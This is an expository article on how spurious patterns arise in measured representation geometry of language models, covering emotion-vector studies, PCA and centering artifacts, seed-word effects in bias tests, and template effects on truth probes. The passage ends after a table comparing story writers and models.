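# Spurious structure in the geometry of neural network representations: how it arises and how to test for it

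## How representation geometry is measured, and what makes a pattern spurious

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers called activations. A language model, for example, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of up to several thousand numbers for every token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The geometry of the network's representations is how the points for different words or statements are arranged relative to one another. Most studies measure this geometry in the residual stream of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

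In language models, representations of the months of the year form a circle, and those of historical years form a smooth curve (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*). Other studies report clusters of related concepts, right angles between unrelated ones, or axes that match the findings of human psychology. Researchers usually offer these shapes as evidence of what the network has learned, often correctly.

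But a shape can also come from the researcher's choice of words, the prompts, the mathematics of the analysis, or trying many analyses until one looks good. Spurious structure is a pattern in the measured geometry that does not support the claim made from it, because the method, the inputs or chance would produce the pattern anyway. Whether a pattern is spurious therefore depends on the claim, so the same circle of points can be good evidence for a modest claim but no evidence for an ambitious one.

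### One analysis from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model represents three emotions: joyful, calm and gloomy. The researcher starts with a stimulus set, a collection of texts that each express one of these emotions. If the same wording surrounds the emotion word in every text, such as "Today I feel ...", that wording is a template.

The researcher runs the model on each text and records the activations. Each token has one activation at every layer, so the researcher has to choose which layer and which tokens to keep. Many studies choose a layer somewhat past the middle and average over the text's tokens. They then average over all texts for the same emotion, which gives one point per emotion. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the rest of the procedure. The numbers here are invented.

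| Emotion | Mean activation | After subtracting the overall mean (6, 4) | Position on first principal component | Human pleasantness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | (8, 7) | (2, 3) | 3.5 | 9 |
| calm | (7, 2) | (1, −2) | −0.7 | 7 |
| gloomy | (3, 3) | (−3, −1) | −2.8 | 2 |

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The raw means of joyful and gloomy have a cosine of 0.998, which would suggest that they are near-synonyms. The cosine is this high because all three points share a large common part, as do real activations on English prose, whatever its subject. The researcher therefore subtracts a reference mean, in this case the average of the three points. This leaves a concept vector for each emotion, a direction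 meant to stand for the concept. The cosine between the joyful and gloomy concept vectors is −0.79, even though the model is the same.

In principal component analysis (PCA), the first component is the direction along which the points are most spread out, the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. In the example, the first component runs along the diagonal and accounts for 75% of the total spread, a share called its explained variance. The second accounts for the other 25%. Researchers interpret a component by comparing it with something outside the model. Here, positions along the first component correlate at 0.91 with the pleasantness ratings, so a researcher might call it a pleasantness axis.

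Clustering methods and probes are also common tools. A clustering method such as k-means sorts the points into k groups, where the researcher chooses k, so that each point is close to the average of its group. With k set to two, it puts calm with gloomy. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that the researcher trains to predict a label from activations, such as whether a text is pleasant or unpleasant. If it predicts well on texts it has not seen, the label can be read from the activations.

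### The running example: 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic did a large-scale analysis of this kind in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. The account of its design and results below follows *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), which rebuilt the analysis step by step on an open model.

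The study starts with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 everyday situations, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence. For each pairing of emotion and situation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories about a character with that emotion, for a total of 205,200 stories. Claude was instructed not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through behavior, dialogue and bodily sensation.

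Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the model on the stories and recorded activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They averaged the activations over tokens from the 50th onward, by which point a story's emotion is normally clear. The vector for an emotion is the mean activation over its stories minus the mean over all 171 emotions, a method called difference of means.

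One further step removes some of what has nothing to do with emotion. The team recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the principal components p₁, p₂, ..., p_K that together explain half of the variance there, and subtracted from each emotion vector v its projection onto them:

v′ = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − (v·p₂)p₂ − ... − (v·p_K)p_K

The idea is that directions along which neutral text varies a lot probably track topic, format or style. When Hollowell applied the same step to the open model Gemma 2 27B, it removed 18% of the raw vectors' variance.

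The study's main result is that the first two principal components of the 171 vectors correlate with human ratings of emotion. The first explains about 27% of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with ratings of valence, meaning how pleasant an emotion is. The second explains about 14% and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, meaning how activated it is. (Hollowell reads these percentages off the original's charts, where one caption gives 26% and 15%.) Valence and arousal are also the two main axes of human emotion ratings, so the study concludes that the model's emotion geometry mirrors human psychology. It also reports that adding the vectors to the model's activations changes its behavior, which is a separate kind of evidence.

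These correlations are substantial, but the two components together hold about 41% of the variance, so most of the differences among the 171 vectors lie in directions that the two-axis map leaves out. Both correlations also use only the 45 words that appear in both the study's list and the human ratings James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977.

In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) used 21 emotions and kept only the activation at the last token of each passage. For each model, Jeong then selected the layer where the emotion vectors were farthest apart in cosine distance. This is a sensible way to find a layer worth studying, but good separation at that layer is not much of a finding, because the layer was chosen for it.

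Jeong also tested extraction from text that the model generates, varying eight details, including the number of prompts, the token position, the layer and the centering method. Agreement between the resulting geometries, on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated, fell to about 0.02 or 0.03 in both models tested. Two researchers could therefore extract emotion vectors from the same model and get almost unrelated geometries.

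### Four ways a pattern can mislead

A strong correlation can arise by chance when the sample is small. The toy correlation of 0.91 is higher than any in the Claude study, but it is worthless as evidence because it rests on only three points. With three points and ratings drawn at random from a normal distribution, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, occurs more than a quarter of the time. This is sampling error, which means the result depends on which cases the researcher happened to include. Using 45 words greatly reduces the error but still leaves a lot of uncertainty. On Gemma, Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.72, and recomputing it on 10,000 random resamples of the 45 words gave a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.85. Claude's 0.81 lies inside that interval, so the two figures give no good reason to think that the models differ.

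A pattern can also be a result that the method guarantees. Once the researcher has subtracted the average of the three emotion vectors from each of them, the vectors must add up to zero, so they cannot all point in similar directions. For n vectors of equal length, the average pairwise cosine must then be −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three emotions and about −0.006 for 171. A researcher who reports that three emotions are "opposed" after this step has mostly described the effect of the subtraction. PCA produces perpendicular axes for any data, and in two dimensions its first component always explains at least half of the variance. K-means will divide even a featureless cloud into ten groups if the number of clusters is set to ten.

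The third possibility is harder to see because the structure is real, but it comes mostly from the inputs rather than the network's computation. Before its first layer, a language model looks up a fixed vector for each token, called an embedding. Hollowell averaged these embeddings over the same stories, without running any layer of the model, and applied the rest of the analysis as before. The first component still correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48, so much of the valence axis can be recovered from the token embeddings alone. The correlation for arousal was only 0.18 in the averaged embeddings, compared with 0.67 deep in the network.

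The arousal correlation also depends on which stories the models are given. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on two sets of stories, one written by each model. The correlation peaked at 0.41 and 0.45 on one set, and at 0.21 or below on the other. A researcher with only the second set might have concluded that these models barely represent arousal.

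Researchers use a null model to separate what the network computes from what it receives. A null model is a version of the network or the data without the claimed structure, which they analyze in the same way as the original. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which networks with random weights still yield plausible explanations.

Finally, the quantity a researcher measures may differ from the quantity in the claim. A successful probe shows that someone can read a label off the activations, but not that the network uses that information. In the running example, the measured quantity is an average over short stories that Claude wrote about characters with a given feeling, while the interesting claim is about emotion concepts in general.

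Hollowell illustrates the problem with interpreting a vector by its peak token, the token that activates it most in a large body of ordinary text. For 90 of the 171 emotion vectors, the peak token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word. Most of the top passages for "desperate" had no relevant emotional content; the vector responded to contractions such as "didn't", and one passage came from a patent for a combustion engine. Randomly chosen directions peak on such tokens even more often, and for most emotions the surrounding passage does fit. The vectors find emotional text fairly well, but the peak token is a poor guide to where in that text the emotion appears. Interpreting a vector by its peak token therefore measures something other than the emotion.

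### Why more activations do not help

Collecting more activations is easy, but it reduces only the first of these problems, and only in part.

Suppose a study uses m words and n texts for each word. Let S be the variance from word to word and E the variance from text to text for the same word. The variance of the overall average is then

S/m + E/(mn)

More texts per word shrink the second term but not the first. Sofroniew and colleagues had 1,200 stories per emotion, enough to estimate the average for each emotion very precisely. But their comparison with human ratings has 45 points, and more stories per emotion would not increase that number.

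Brain imaging has the same problem. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, point out that a study of a few nouns, such as "chair", "house" and "tree", tends to be presented as a study of nouns in general. The standard analysis treats participants as a sample from a population but treats the words or pictures as the whole population. In simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, a model that accounted for those differences reduced the standardized effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants without adding stimuli made the standard analysis overstate the effect more, because its estimate became more precise but was still an average over the same few stimuli.

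Larger samples do not reduce the other three kinds of error. The estimate converges on a value that doesn't support the claim. *COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026) shows how convincing such an error can look in systems that score a person's speech by its similarity to psychiatric questionnaire items such as "trouble sleeping". Items with similar wording match the same stretches of speech, so their scores rise and fall together whatever the speaker feels. In a simulation where speech carried no information about symptoms, the correlations among items still matched the true symptom structure at 0.47, because the true structure partly resembled the similarities in wording. Lin then applied whitening, a linear change of coordinates that gives all directions equal variance and no correlation, here computed from the similarity of the item texts, and the match dropped to 0.01.

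In real clinical interviews, the item pattern correlated at 0.92 between two separate groups of participants. That is an excellent replication by ordinary standards, but it was due to the measurement procedure. The pattern followed the wording of the items more closely than it followed the participants' own answers. It still agreed with those answers when Lin assigned each participant someone else's, because the pattern compares items across the whole group and does not depend on who gave which answers.

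Several incompatible explanations may fit the network equally well, a problem that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls non-identifiability. More data of the same kind and better estimates of uncertainty do not resolve it. The researcher has to run a different kind of test, such as intervening on one component at a time.

### Reproduction and replication

When a second team gets the same result, its significance depends on what that team did. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results across studies that each obtain their own data. Usage varies between fields, and some definitions contradict each other, as *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*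 (2025) notes. Here, reproducing a result means rerunning the same analysis on the same data, and replicating it means repeating the study with new data or a new model.

By this standard, no outside researcher can currently reproduce the Claude result, because Sofroniew and colleagues released neither their code nor their stories, and the model's weights are not public. Replication is still possible, and several teams have tried it on open models. Hollowell found that the first two components explain 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance in Gemma, close to the original figures for Claude.

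Neither reproducing nor replicating a result shows that a claim is true. Rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty answer, and the National Academies warn that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct. Hollowell deliberately kept the original study's word list, story prompt, token rule and human ratings, and had the same model write the new stories. That was the right way to test whether the result depends on Claude's own activations, but any part of the pattern produced by the word list or the stories would appear in both studies.

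## How the choice of words shapes the result

A word list, such as the 171 emotions Hollowell reused, sets the mean the researcher subtracts, limits the directions PCA can find, and determines how evenly the points fall around the center of the plot.

In the invented example, joyful (8, 7), calm (7, 2) and gloomy (3, 3) had a mean of (6, 4). Suppose the researcher adds two more unhappy words, miserable at (2, 4) and dejected at (4, 2). The mean moves to (4.8, 3.6), which changes every concept vector. The cosine between joyful and calm rises from −0.50 to 0.13, although the network's activations for both words are unchanged. The first principal component also turns by about 15 degrees.

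PCA works only with differences among the listed words. A list of n words gives at most n − 1 directions, and subtracting the mean removes anything that all the words share. The variance along a contrast also depends on how the words are divided between its two sides. If a share p of the list belongs to one group and the rest to another, and the group averages are a distance d apart, the contrast contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance. An even split contributes 0.25d², but if only one word in ten is in the smaller group, the contribution falls to 0.09d², and the same contrast could drop from the first component to a later one.

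Population geneticists know this problem well, because they use PCA to map groups of people by their DNA. *Theoretical Formulation of Principal Components Analysis* gives an example of three populations with identical variances and covariances that are unevenly spaced on the plot only because their sample sizes differ. *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* explains the distortion mathematically. The usual remedy is equal sampling, but *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* argues that this works only for populations arranged symmetrically, which real ones are not. For emotion words, it is unclear what an equal sample would be. In Gemma, the vector for "afraid" has a cosine of 0.987 with "scared" and 0.983 with "frightened", and one could reasonably count these as three emotions or as one.

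### Analogies and the words the code leaves out

Much of the evidence about word lists comes from static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Researchers don't have to choose a prompt or layer when using these embeddings, so they can easily isolate the effect of the chosen words.

The best-known finding about these embeddings is that king − man + woman lands near queen. To complete "a is to a\* as b is to ...", the program computes a\* − a + b and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. But the usual code excludes a, a\* and b as answers. When Linzen (2016) removed that restriction in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was b in 93% of cases and a\* in another 5%.

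The restriction matters most when the answer is supposed to reveal a stereotype. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) made such analogies famous as evidence of gender bias. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) repeated the well-known queries, allowing any word as the answer. The answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" was "computer programmer", and the answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" was "doctor". On the standard set of analogy questions, accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21.

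A little algebra shows why b usually wins. Let all word vectors have length 1, let b\* be the correct answer, and write o = a\* − a and o′ = b\* − b for the two offsets. Then b\* beats b only if

o · o′ > |o′|²/2

For the arithmetic to work, offsets of equal length must have a cosine above 0.5. According to *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), the central problem is that the offsets in the tested pairs are not similar enough. They may still have something in common, because even a cosine of 0.3, which would fail the test, is well above what two random directions in 300 dimensions usually have, which is rarely as high as 0.2.

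Success with the restriction in place is weak evidence too. Linzen tried a baseline that ignores the offset and returns the nearest neighbor of b, and it solved 70% of the plural analogies. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solved 45%. "Bananas" is close to "banana" regardless of the offset. Many of these questions therefore test whether related words are neighbors.

### Seed words and bias scores

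Association tests measure a word against two short lists of seed words, which stand for the ends of a dimension such as male and female. The most common is the Word Embedding Association Test, introduced by Aylin Caliskan and colleagues in 2017. For a word w and seed lists X and Y, it computes

s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the words in X) − (mean cosine of w with the words in Y)

and compares the average score of one set of target words with that of another. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed how easily the seeds can determine the outcome. With the seeds "masculine" and "feminine", "door" is more male than "curtain". With "man" and "woman", it is more female. Both results have the largest possible effect size, 2, and a p-value of 0.0.

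With only two target words, that effect size is always 2 or −2, because the test divides the difference between the two scores by their standard deviation, which for two numbers is half the distance between them. Word frequency can also make a neutral word score as gendered unless the seed words are equally common, because frequent words tend to have longer vectors and the cosine divides by length.

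The choice of words also affects results when the words are more standard than "door" and "curtain". Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested 320 professions with ten commonly used pairs, such as she/he and woman/man. On one measure, "surgeon" leans male with she/he and female with woman/man. On another, "surgeon" leans male and "surgeons" leans female even with the same pair. On two of the measures, only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way with all ten pairs, and on a third, fewer than 15% did. If every pair assigned directions by coin flip, about one profession in 500 would lean the same way with all ten. The pairs therefore measure something in common, but a score from a single pair is an unreliable measure of it.

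In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers. They imagined a scholar who asks whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history and biography. The two kinds of review differ a lot with some published lists of female words and hardly at all with others, so the conclusion depends on which list the scholar uses. Some lists also include words that assume the association being tested. One list for "domestic work" includes "mom", so a researcher who used it to test whether housework is associated with women would find an association.

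How the words are paired also affects the result. When Antoniak and Mimno applied PCA to the differences within gender pairs such as she/he and man/woman, one component dominated. When they shuffled the same words into new pairs, the dominant component disappeared, as one would expect, since a pair like she/father mixes gender with kinship. But for social class, with pairs such as richest/poorest, shuffling produced a component that explained more variance than the one from the intended pairs. High explained variance therefore doesn't prove that a component represents the intended concept.

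In *[Re] Badder Seeds*, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the analysis without the original code and reproduced most of it. The original analysis had found that more similar seed lists gave components that explained less variance. The reproduction found the same relation in Wikipedia and newspaper text, but in book reviews it was almost absent or slightly reversed.

### The valence balance of the 171 emotions

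In Gemma, 93 of the 171 emotions fall on the negative half of the first component, the valence axis. Hollowell tested whether this tilt comes from the model leaning toward negative emotion or from the word list, using human valence ratings from NRC-VAD, a large lexicon that covers 161 of the words. Hollowell fitted a line that predicts each emotion's position on the axis from its rating, then examined the residuals, the gaps between predicted and actual positions.

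The residuals do not lean negative, as they should if Gemma placed emotions further to the negative side than their ratings warrant. Their median is +0.05 standard deviations, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test of whether they center on zero gives p = 0.99. The ratings alone would put 101 of the 161 words on the negative side, but only 88 are there. Hollowell concludes that the tilt comes from the word list.

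That conclusion is right, but the p-value adds little support for it. In an ordinary regression with an intercept, the residuals always average exactly zero, so if the model shifted every emotion equally toward the negative side, the intercept would absorb the shift. The test can detect only a lopsided spread of residuals.

The zero point of the axis is the average of the 171 words, so the count on each side shows how the words lie relative to one another, not whether the model as a whole leans toward one side. Measuring such a lean would require a zero point from outside the list, such as the model's activations on neutral text. The imbalance is also small. If a coin flip decided each word's side, 93 or more would be negative about one time in seven.

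### Why arousal needs a long list

The word list has a larger effect on arousal. The correlation of 0.67 between Gemma's second component and human arousal ratings uses 45 rated words, but the component comes from a PCA on all 171 words. When Hollowell refitted the PCA on the 45 rated words alone, arousal no longer aligned with the second component.

This probably happens because the second and third components explain nearly the same share of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%. The cloud of points is almost round in the plane of those two components, so changing a few words can change which direction is longest, and PCA's axes rotate with it. Arousal can stay in the plane while the axes rotate. On all 171 words, the best mixture of the second and third components correlates with arousal at 0.75, better than the second component alone.

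Climate scientists use a rule of thumb for this situation, due to Gerald North and colleagues, which *The curse of isotropy* (2023) examines. In its usual form, two neighboring components are too close to tell apart if the gap between their variances, as a fraction of the larger one, is below

2√(2/n) / (1 + √(2/n))

where n is the number of points. The gap here is 0.13. The threshold is 0.43 for 27 words, 0.35 for 45 and 0.20 for 171, so even the full list is too short. It would take nearly 400 words to bring the threshold down to 0.13. The rule assumes independent random draws, which emotion words are not, and *The curse of isotropy* argues that it understates the problem.

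This helps to explain an apparent contradiction between studies. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for 27 emotions from open models. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first component correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. Hollowell then drew random sets of 27 words from the full list of 171 and refitted the PCA on each. In two-thirds of the sets, arousal moved off the second component. The median correlation with arousal was 0.43, and the middle half ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. A short word list can therefore hide an arousal axis that appears in the same model with the full list.

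Hollowell also checked two rival explanations. Skipping the step that removes directions found in neutral text left the correlation at 0.62, and switching to the NRC-VAD ratings left it at 0.64. The comparison with Sun and colleagues is inexact, however. Their 0.54 is the best result for any component, while Hollowell's 0.43 is for the second component only, and Hollowell used random sets of 27 words rather than their 27 labels. The two studies also used different texts and models. List size is therefore a sufficient explanation but may not be the only one.

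Sun and colleagues recovered arousal by combining several components in a regression, with a correlation of 0.87. Some of that is probably overfitting, because there were only 27 emotions. An ordinary regression on ten components would explain 38% of the variance in random ratings, on average, for a correlation of about 0.6. They used ridge regression, which limits overfitting by keeping the weights small. When they applied the resulting axes to 44,728 single words, valence correlated with human ratings at 0.71 in the best layer and arousal at only 0.23. They attribute the low figure to the lack of context, since how activated a word sounds depends on the situation. Steering provides better support, since adding the arousal direction to the model's activations raised the arousal of the text it wrote.

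The statement "the second component is arousal" describes the result for one word list. "The leading components contain information about arousal" is much more likely to remain true if the list changes.

### Checks on a word list

A bootstrap over words estimates how much a result depends on which words are in the sample. Each resample draws 45 words with replacement from the 45 rated ones, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For Gemma's valence correlation of 0.72, this gives an interval from 0.54 to 0.85. For the arousal correlation of 0.67, the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.80. Resampling the stories instead would give much narrower intervals, but they would show only how precisely the points for these 45 words are estimated, not how much the result would vary with other words.

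Hollowell's intervals are probably also too narrow. They keep the axes fitted to the full list fixed, so they leave out the rotation that moves arousal off its component. Refitting the PCA on each resample of the whole list would include that rotation. The intervals also treat near-synonyms as independent cases. Resampling whole families of words would correct this, though no bootstrap can account for words that were never on the list.

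Leaving out one category of words at a time shows whether the result depends on a single category. Gemma's valence axis has "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened" at its negative end, and one of the clusters Hollowell found contains 29 words for fear and overwhelm. If the valence correlation collapsed without those 29 words, "fear" would be a better name for the axis. The researcher has to recompute the mean and the PCA after each removal, because otherwise the removed words still affect the axes. If the correlation survives every removal, no single category is responsible for it, but the test would miss a flaw common to all the categories.

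*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) applies a similar check to language models' judgments of stories. Its questions use pairs of opposed evaluative words, and the analysis drops each pair in turn. In one version of the task, the median correlation between results was 0.82 when the word pair changed and the model stayed the same, and 0.72 when the model changed and the pair stayed the same, so the choice of words mattered slightly less than the choice of model. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeats its analysis over twenty divisions of its topics and gets the same ordering of three languages in all 77 valid comparisons. The paper notes that the divisions reuse the same observations, so this agreement shows that the result is insensitive to the choice of division but is not a replication on independent data.

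A word list from an independent source is a harder test. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) replaced the short lists of pleasant and unpleasant words in the association test with larger ones from LIWC, a lexicon built for psychological text analysis. For emotions, a researcher could rerun the study with every emotion word in such a lexicon. Hollowell replaced only the ratings, and the arousal correlation was 0.67, 0.50 or 0.64 depending on the lexicon. The axis is therefore not specific to one set of human ratings, but all three comparisons use the same 171 vectors. Even a new word list may share the old one's faults if both come from the same tradition in psychology.

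Researchers can also fit the axes on some words and test them on others. *MAxBench* (2026) requires this of methods that recover the geometry of a concept such as animals. The recovered shape should also contain animals that were not used to find it. This guards against overfitting, but only for new words that resemble those used for fitting.

Random word lists show how much structure the method finds when the words weren't chosen to express a concept. Antoniak and Mimno built each list from a random word and its four nearest neighbors, controlling for frequency and part of speech. They scored how far apart an axis places two lists within the whole vocabulary, on a scale from 0 to 1. One generated pair, "mile, miles, yards, yard, feet" and "example, instance, purposes, explanation, shorthand", scored 1.000 after rounding, so near-perfect separation is evidently easy to get. A published contrast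 between career and family words scored 0.933 in a different body of text. Tests of whitening use made-up categories for the same purpose.

For language models, the random words should also match the originals in token count, because a model may represent a word differently at its last token when the word is split into several. Gemma splits 31 of the 171 emotion words. Token count matters most when the researcher records activations at the word itself, and less in the emotion study, where the stories are written to avoid the word. Even a matched random list is a weak comparison, because its words share no theme. Running the same analysis on 171 occupations would be a stricter test of the claim that emotions have a special geometry.

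Finally, the researcher can fix the list before seeing any results. Nissim and colleagues describe a study of bias by Thomas Manzini and colleagues that went through three versions with different analogies. In the first, Manzini and colleagues had accidentally run their queries backward, and they still found stereotypes by looking through the top answers. In a later version, one reported answer had an average rank of 7,172. Fixing the list in advance, along with a rule for which answers count, prevents researchers from selecting queries and answers after seeing the results. The list can still be a poor one, however. Seven of the 18 papers that Antoniak and Mimno surveyed reused seeds from earlier work, and a reused list is fixed in advance but keeps its original mistakes.

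## How prompts, templates and source texts shape the result

After choosing the word list, the researcher has to put each word or statement into a text. A language model's activation for "gloomy" depends on the sentence or story the word appears in, and subtracting a mean may not remove the effect of the surrounding text.

### How wording gets into an activation

In most transformer language models, attention lets each token's activation draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In "Today I feel gloomy about the move", the activation at "gloomy" can contain information from "Today I feel" but not from "about the move". Only the last token can draw on the whole text, so many studies measure activations there. But the model also uses the last token's activation to predict the next word. If the text ends with "Answer:", the model uses that activation to begin its answer, so the activation depends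 on the instruction as well as the content.

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six models the same stories or images after different prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" At the last token, the difference between the two sets of activations was tiny in the first layers and grew almost steadily with depth. The prompts also changed the distances between items, generally moving items closer together when they shared the property asked about.

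A prompt doesn't need to be relevant to the task to have an effect. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (2025), Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy trained probes on three older models, using texts with and without a prompt in front. Some prompts fitted the probe's task, some fitted a different task, and some were random words such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?" With toxic comments and film reviews, almost any prompt, even random words, improved the probes on BERT, while prompts made the probes on GPT-2 worse. Relevant prompts did not consistently help more than irrelevant ones. But the effects were often small. On a related measure of how well the classes separate, the kinds of prompt differed by less than one point out of 100.

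Longer texts about the same concept also tend to share other features. Stories about desperate people, for example, may have shorter sentences and more dialogue than stories about serene people, and a "desperate" vector would then partly represent dialogue. Sofroniew and colleagues controlled for topic by using the same situations for every emotion, but they did not control for length or style, and a single model wrote all the stories.

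### Truth directions under five templates

Much of the evidence on templates comes from research on how language models represent truth. Several earlier studies trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones and argued that the "truth direction" they found is universal in some respects. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested how far this claim holds when the task, layer and template change.

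The experiments used nine tasks, each with 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true. Three tasks required recalling facts about cities: a simple fact ("The city of Paris is in France."), a negated fact and a pair of facts. Three required counting, such as checking whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. The other three were arithmetic equations with one, two or three operations. The models were two versions of Llama and two of Gemma, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

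Poulis and colleagues used five templates. One was the bare statement, and the other four put an instruction before it, such as "Is the following correct?", and "Answer:" after it. For each task, template and layer, they trained a logistic probe on the last token's activation and took the probe's weight vector as the truth direction.

For the three recall tasks, the directions from the bare statement and from "Is the following correct?" were almost perpendicular. For counting and arithmetic, they were also far apart in the early and middle layers but became more similar in the last layers. The four templates with instructions were worded differently but gave similar directions.

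A low cosine between two probes is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. The recall tasks had 1,116 training statements, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of the activations. In that situation a linear probe can normally separate any labels, even random ones, and many different directions fit the training data equally well. The probes for the instructed templates did agree, so the procedure can give similar directions, but it is better to test whether a probe still works on another template.

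The study measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. When the researchers applied probes trained on bare statements to statements inside the template "Is the following correct?", performance on simple and negated facts dropped sharply at certain layers. Performance on the counting tasks was consistently much lower. Arithmetic probes lost less, and their largest drop came at layer 12, where the probe scored only about 0.65 even on its own template.

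A template that shifts all activations by the same amount cannot explain these losses, because it adds the same number to every score and leaves the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. Accuracy at a fixed cutoff could still fall sharply, and a monitoring system that flags false statements would need such a cutoff.

The template also affects whether truth looks universal across tasks. With bare statements, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic scored 0.96 on the recall tasks at layer 25, but a probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly. With instructions, the one-step probe scored 1.0 and the two-step probe 0.96. A researcher who used only one template would therefore reach a different conclusion about whether two-step arithmetic and factual recall have much in common, depending on the template. In the Gemma models, though, the instructions mainly improved transfer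 from counting to recall. No template made probes transfer well to harder tasks. A probe trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on counting over five, while a probe trained on five cities reached 0.82.

Adding the word "not" to statements can make a probe rank false ones above true ones. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on simple facts had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. A probe that detects whether the city and country belong together would be expected to do this, because they belong together in a true simple statement but not in a true negated one. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and one that ignores negation explained about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about a third each, and by layer 16 the second explained more than the first. An earlier study by Lennart Bürger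 and colleagues, which looked only at layer 12, had described truth as a two-dimensional structure made up of these two directions. Poulis and colleagues conclude that this structure reflects an intermediate stage of the model's processing.

### What the template effect consists of

Poulis and colleagues attribute the change in direction to the instruction, but their control experiments suggest that much of it comes from the word "Answer". When they kept "Is the following correct?" and removed "Answer:", the truth direction stayed close to the one from bare statements. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a period made little difference. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the instruction with "Read the following sentence." or the nonsense "Green table running bright.", the direction still moved far from the bare-statement one in most layers, though not as far as with a real instruction.

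The instruction had little effect on its own, while the answer cue had a large effect even when it followed nonsense. The bare-statement probe reads the period at the end of the sentence, whereas the other probes read a token where an answer is expected. Much of the difference therefore comes from the token's position, which is easy to confuse with the effect of wording when comparing prompts.

Other researchers have found concept directions that hardly depend on the template. In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that control robots from images and written instructions. They extracted directions for objects such as knives and gasoline, so that a safety system could weaken the dangerous ones before the robot acted. To check for template effects, they extracted each direction again from differently worded commands, such as "move the knife to ..." and "pick up the knife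 and ...". Directions for the same object under different templates were much more similar than directions for different objects under the same template. The safety system also worked about equally well with either of two template families, letting through 8.1% of attacks with one and 8.7% with the other.

The two results are compatible. Every template in Wen and colleagues' test contains the word "knife", so the direction can come largely from the word itself. By contrast, the model has to infer that "The city of Paris is in France" is true, because no word in the sentence marks it as true. The robot templates are also all commands, while the truth templates range from a bare sentence to a question with an answer cue. Poulis and colleagues also found stable directions among the instructed templates, which resemble each other about as much as the robot commands do. Stability across similar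 templates is therefore weak evidence of stability across different kinds of prompt.

### The same emotions from different texts

Researchers who extract concepts from stories now usually have another language model write them. Van der Ben and colleagues compared two story sets, one written by each of the models they were studying, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and one set gave a much clearer arousal axis than the other. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer for each pairing of writer and model.

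| Writer of the stories | Model analyzed | Valence (first component) | Arousal (second component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

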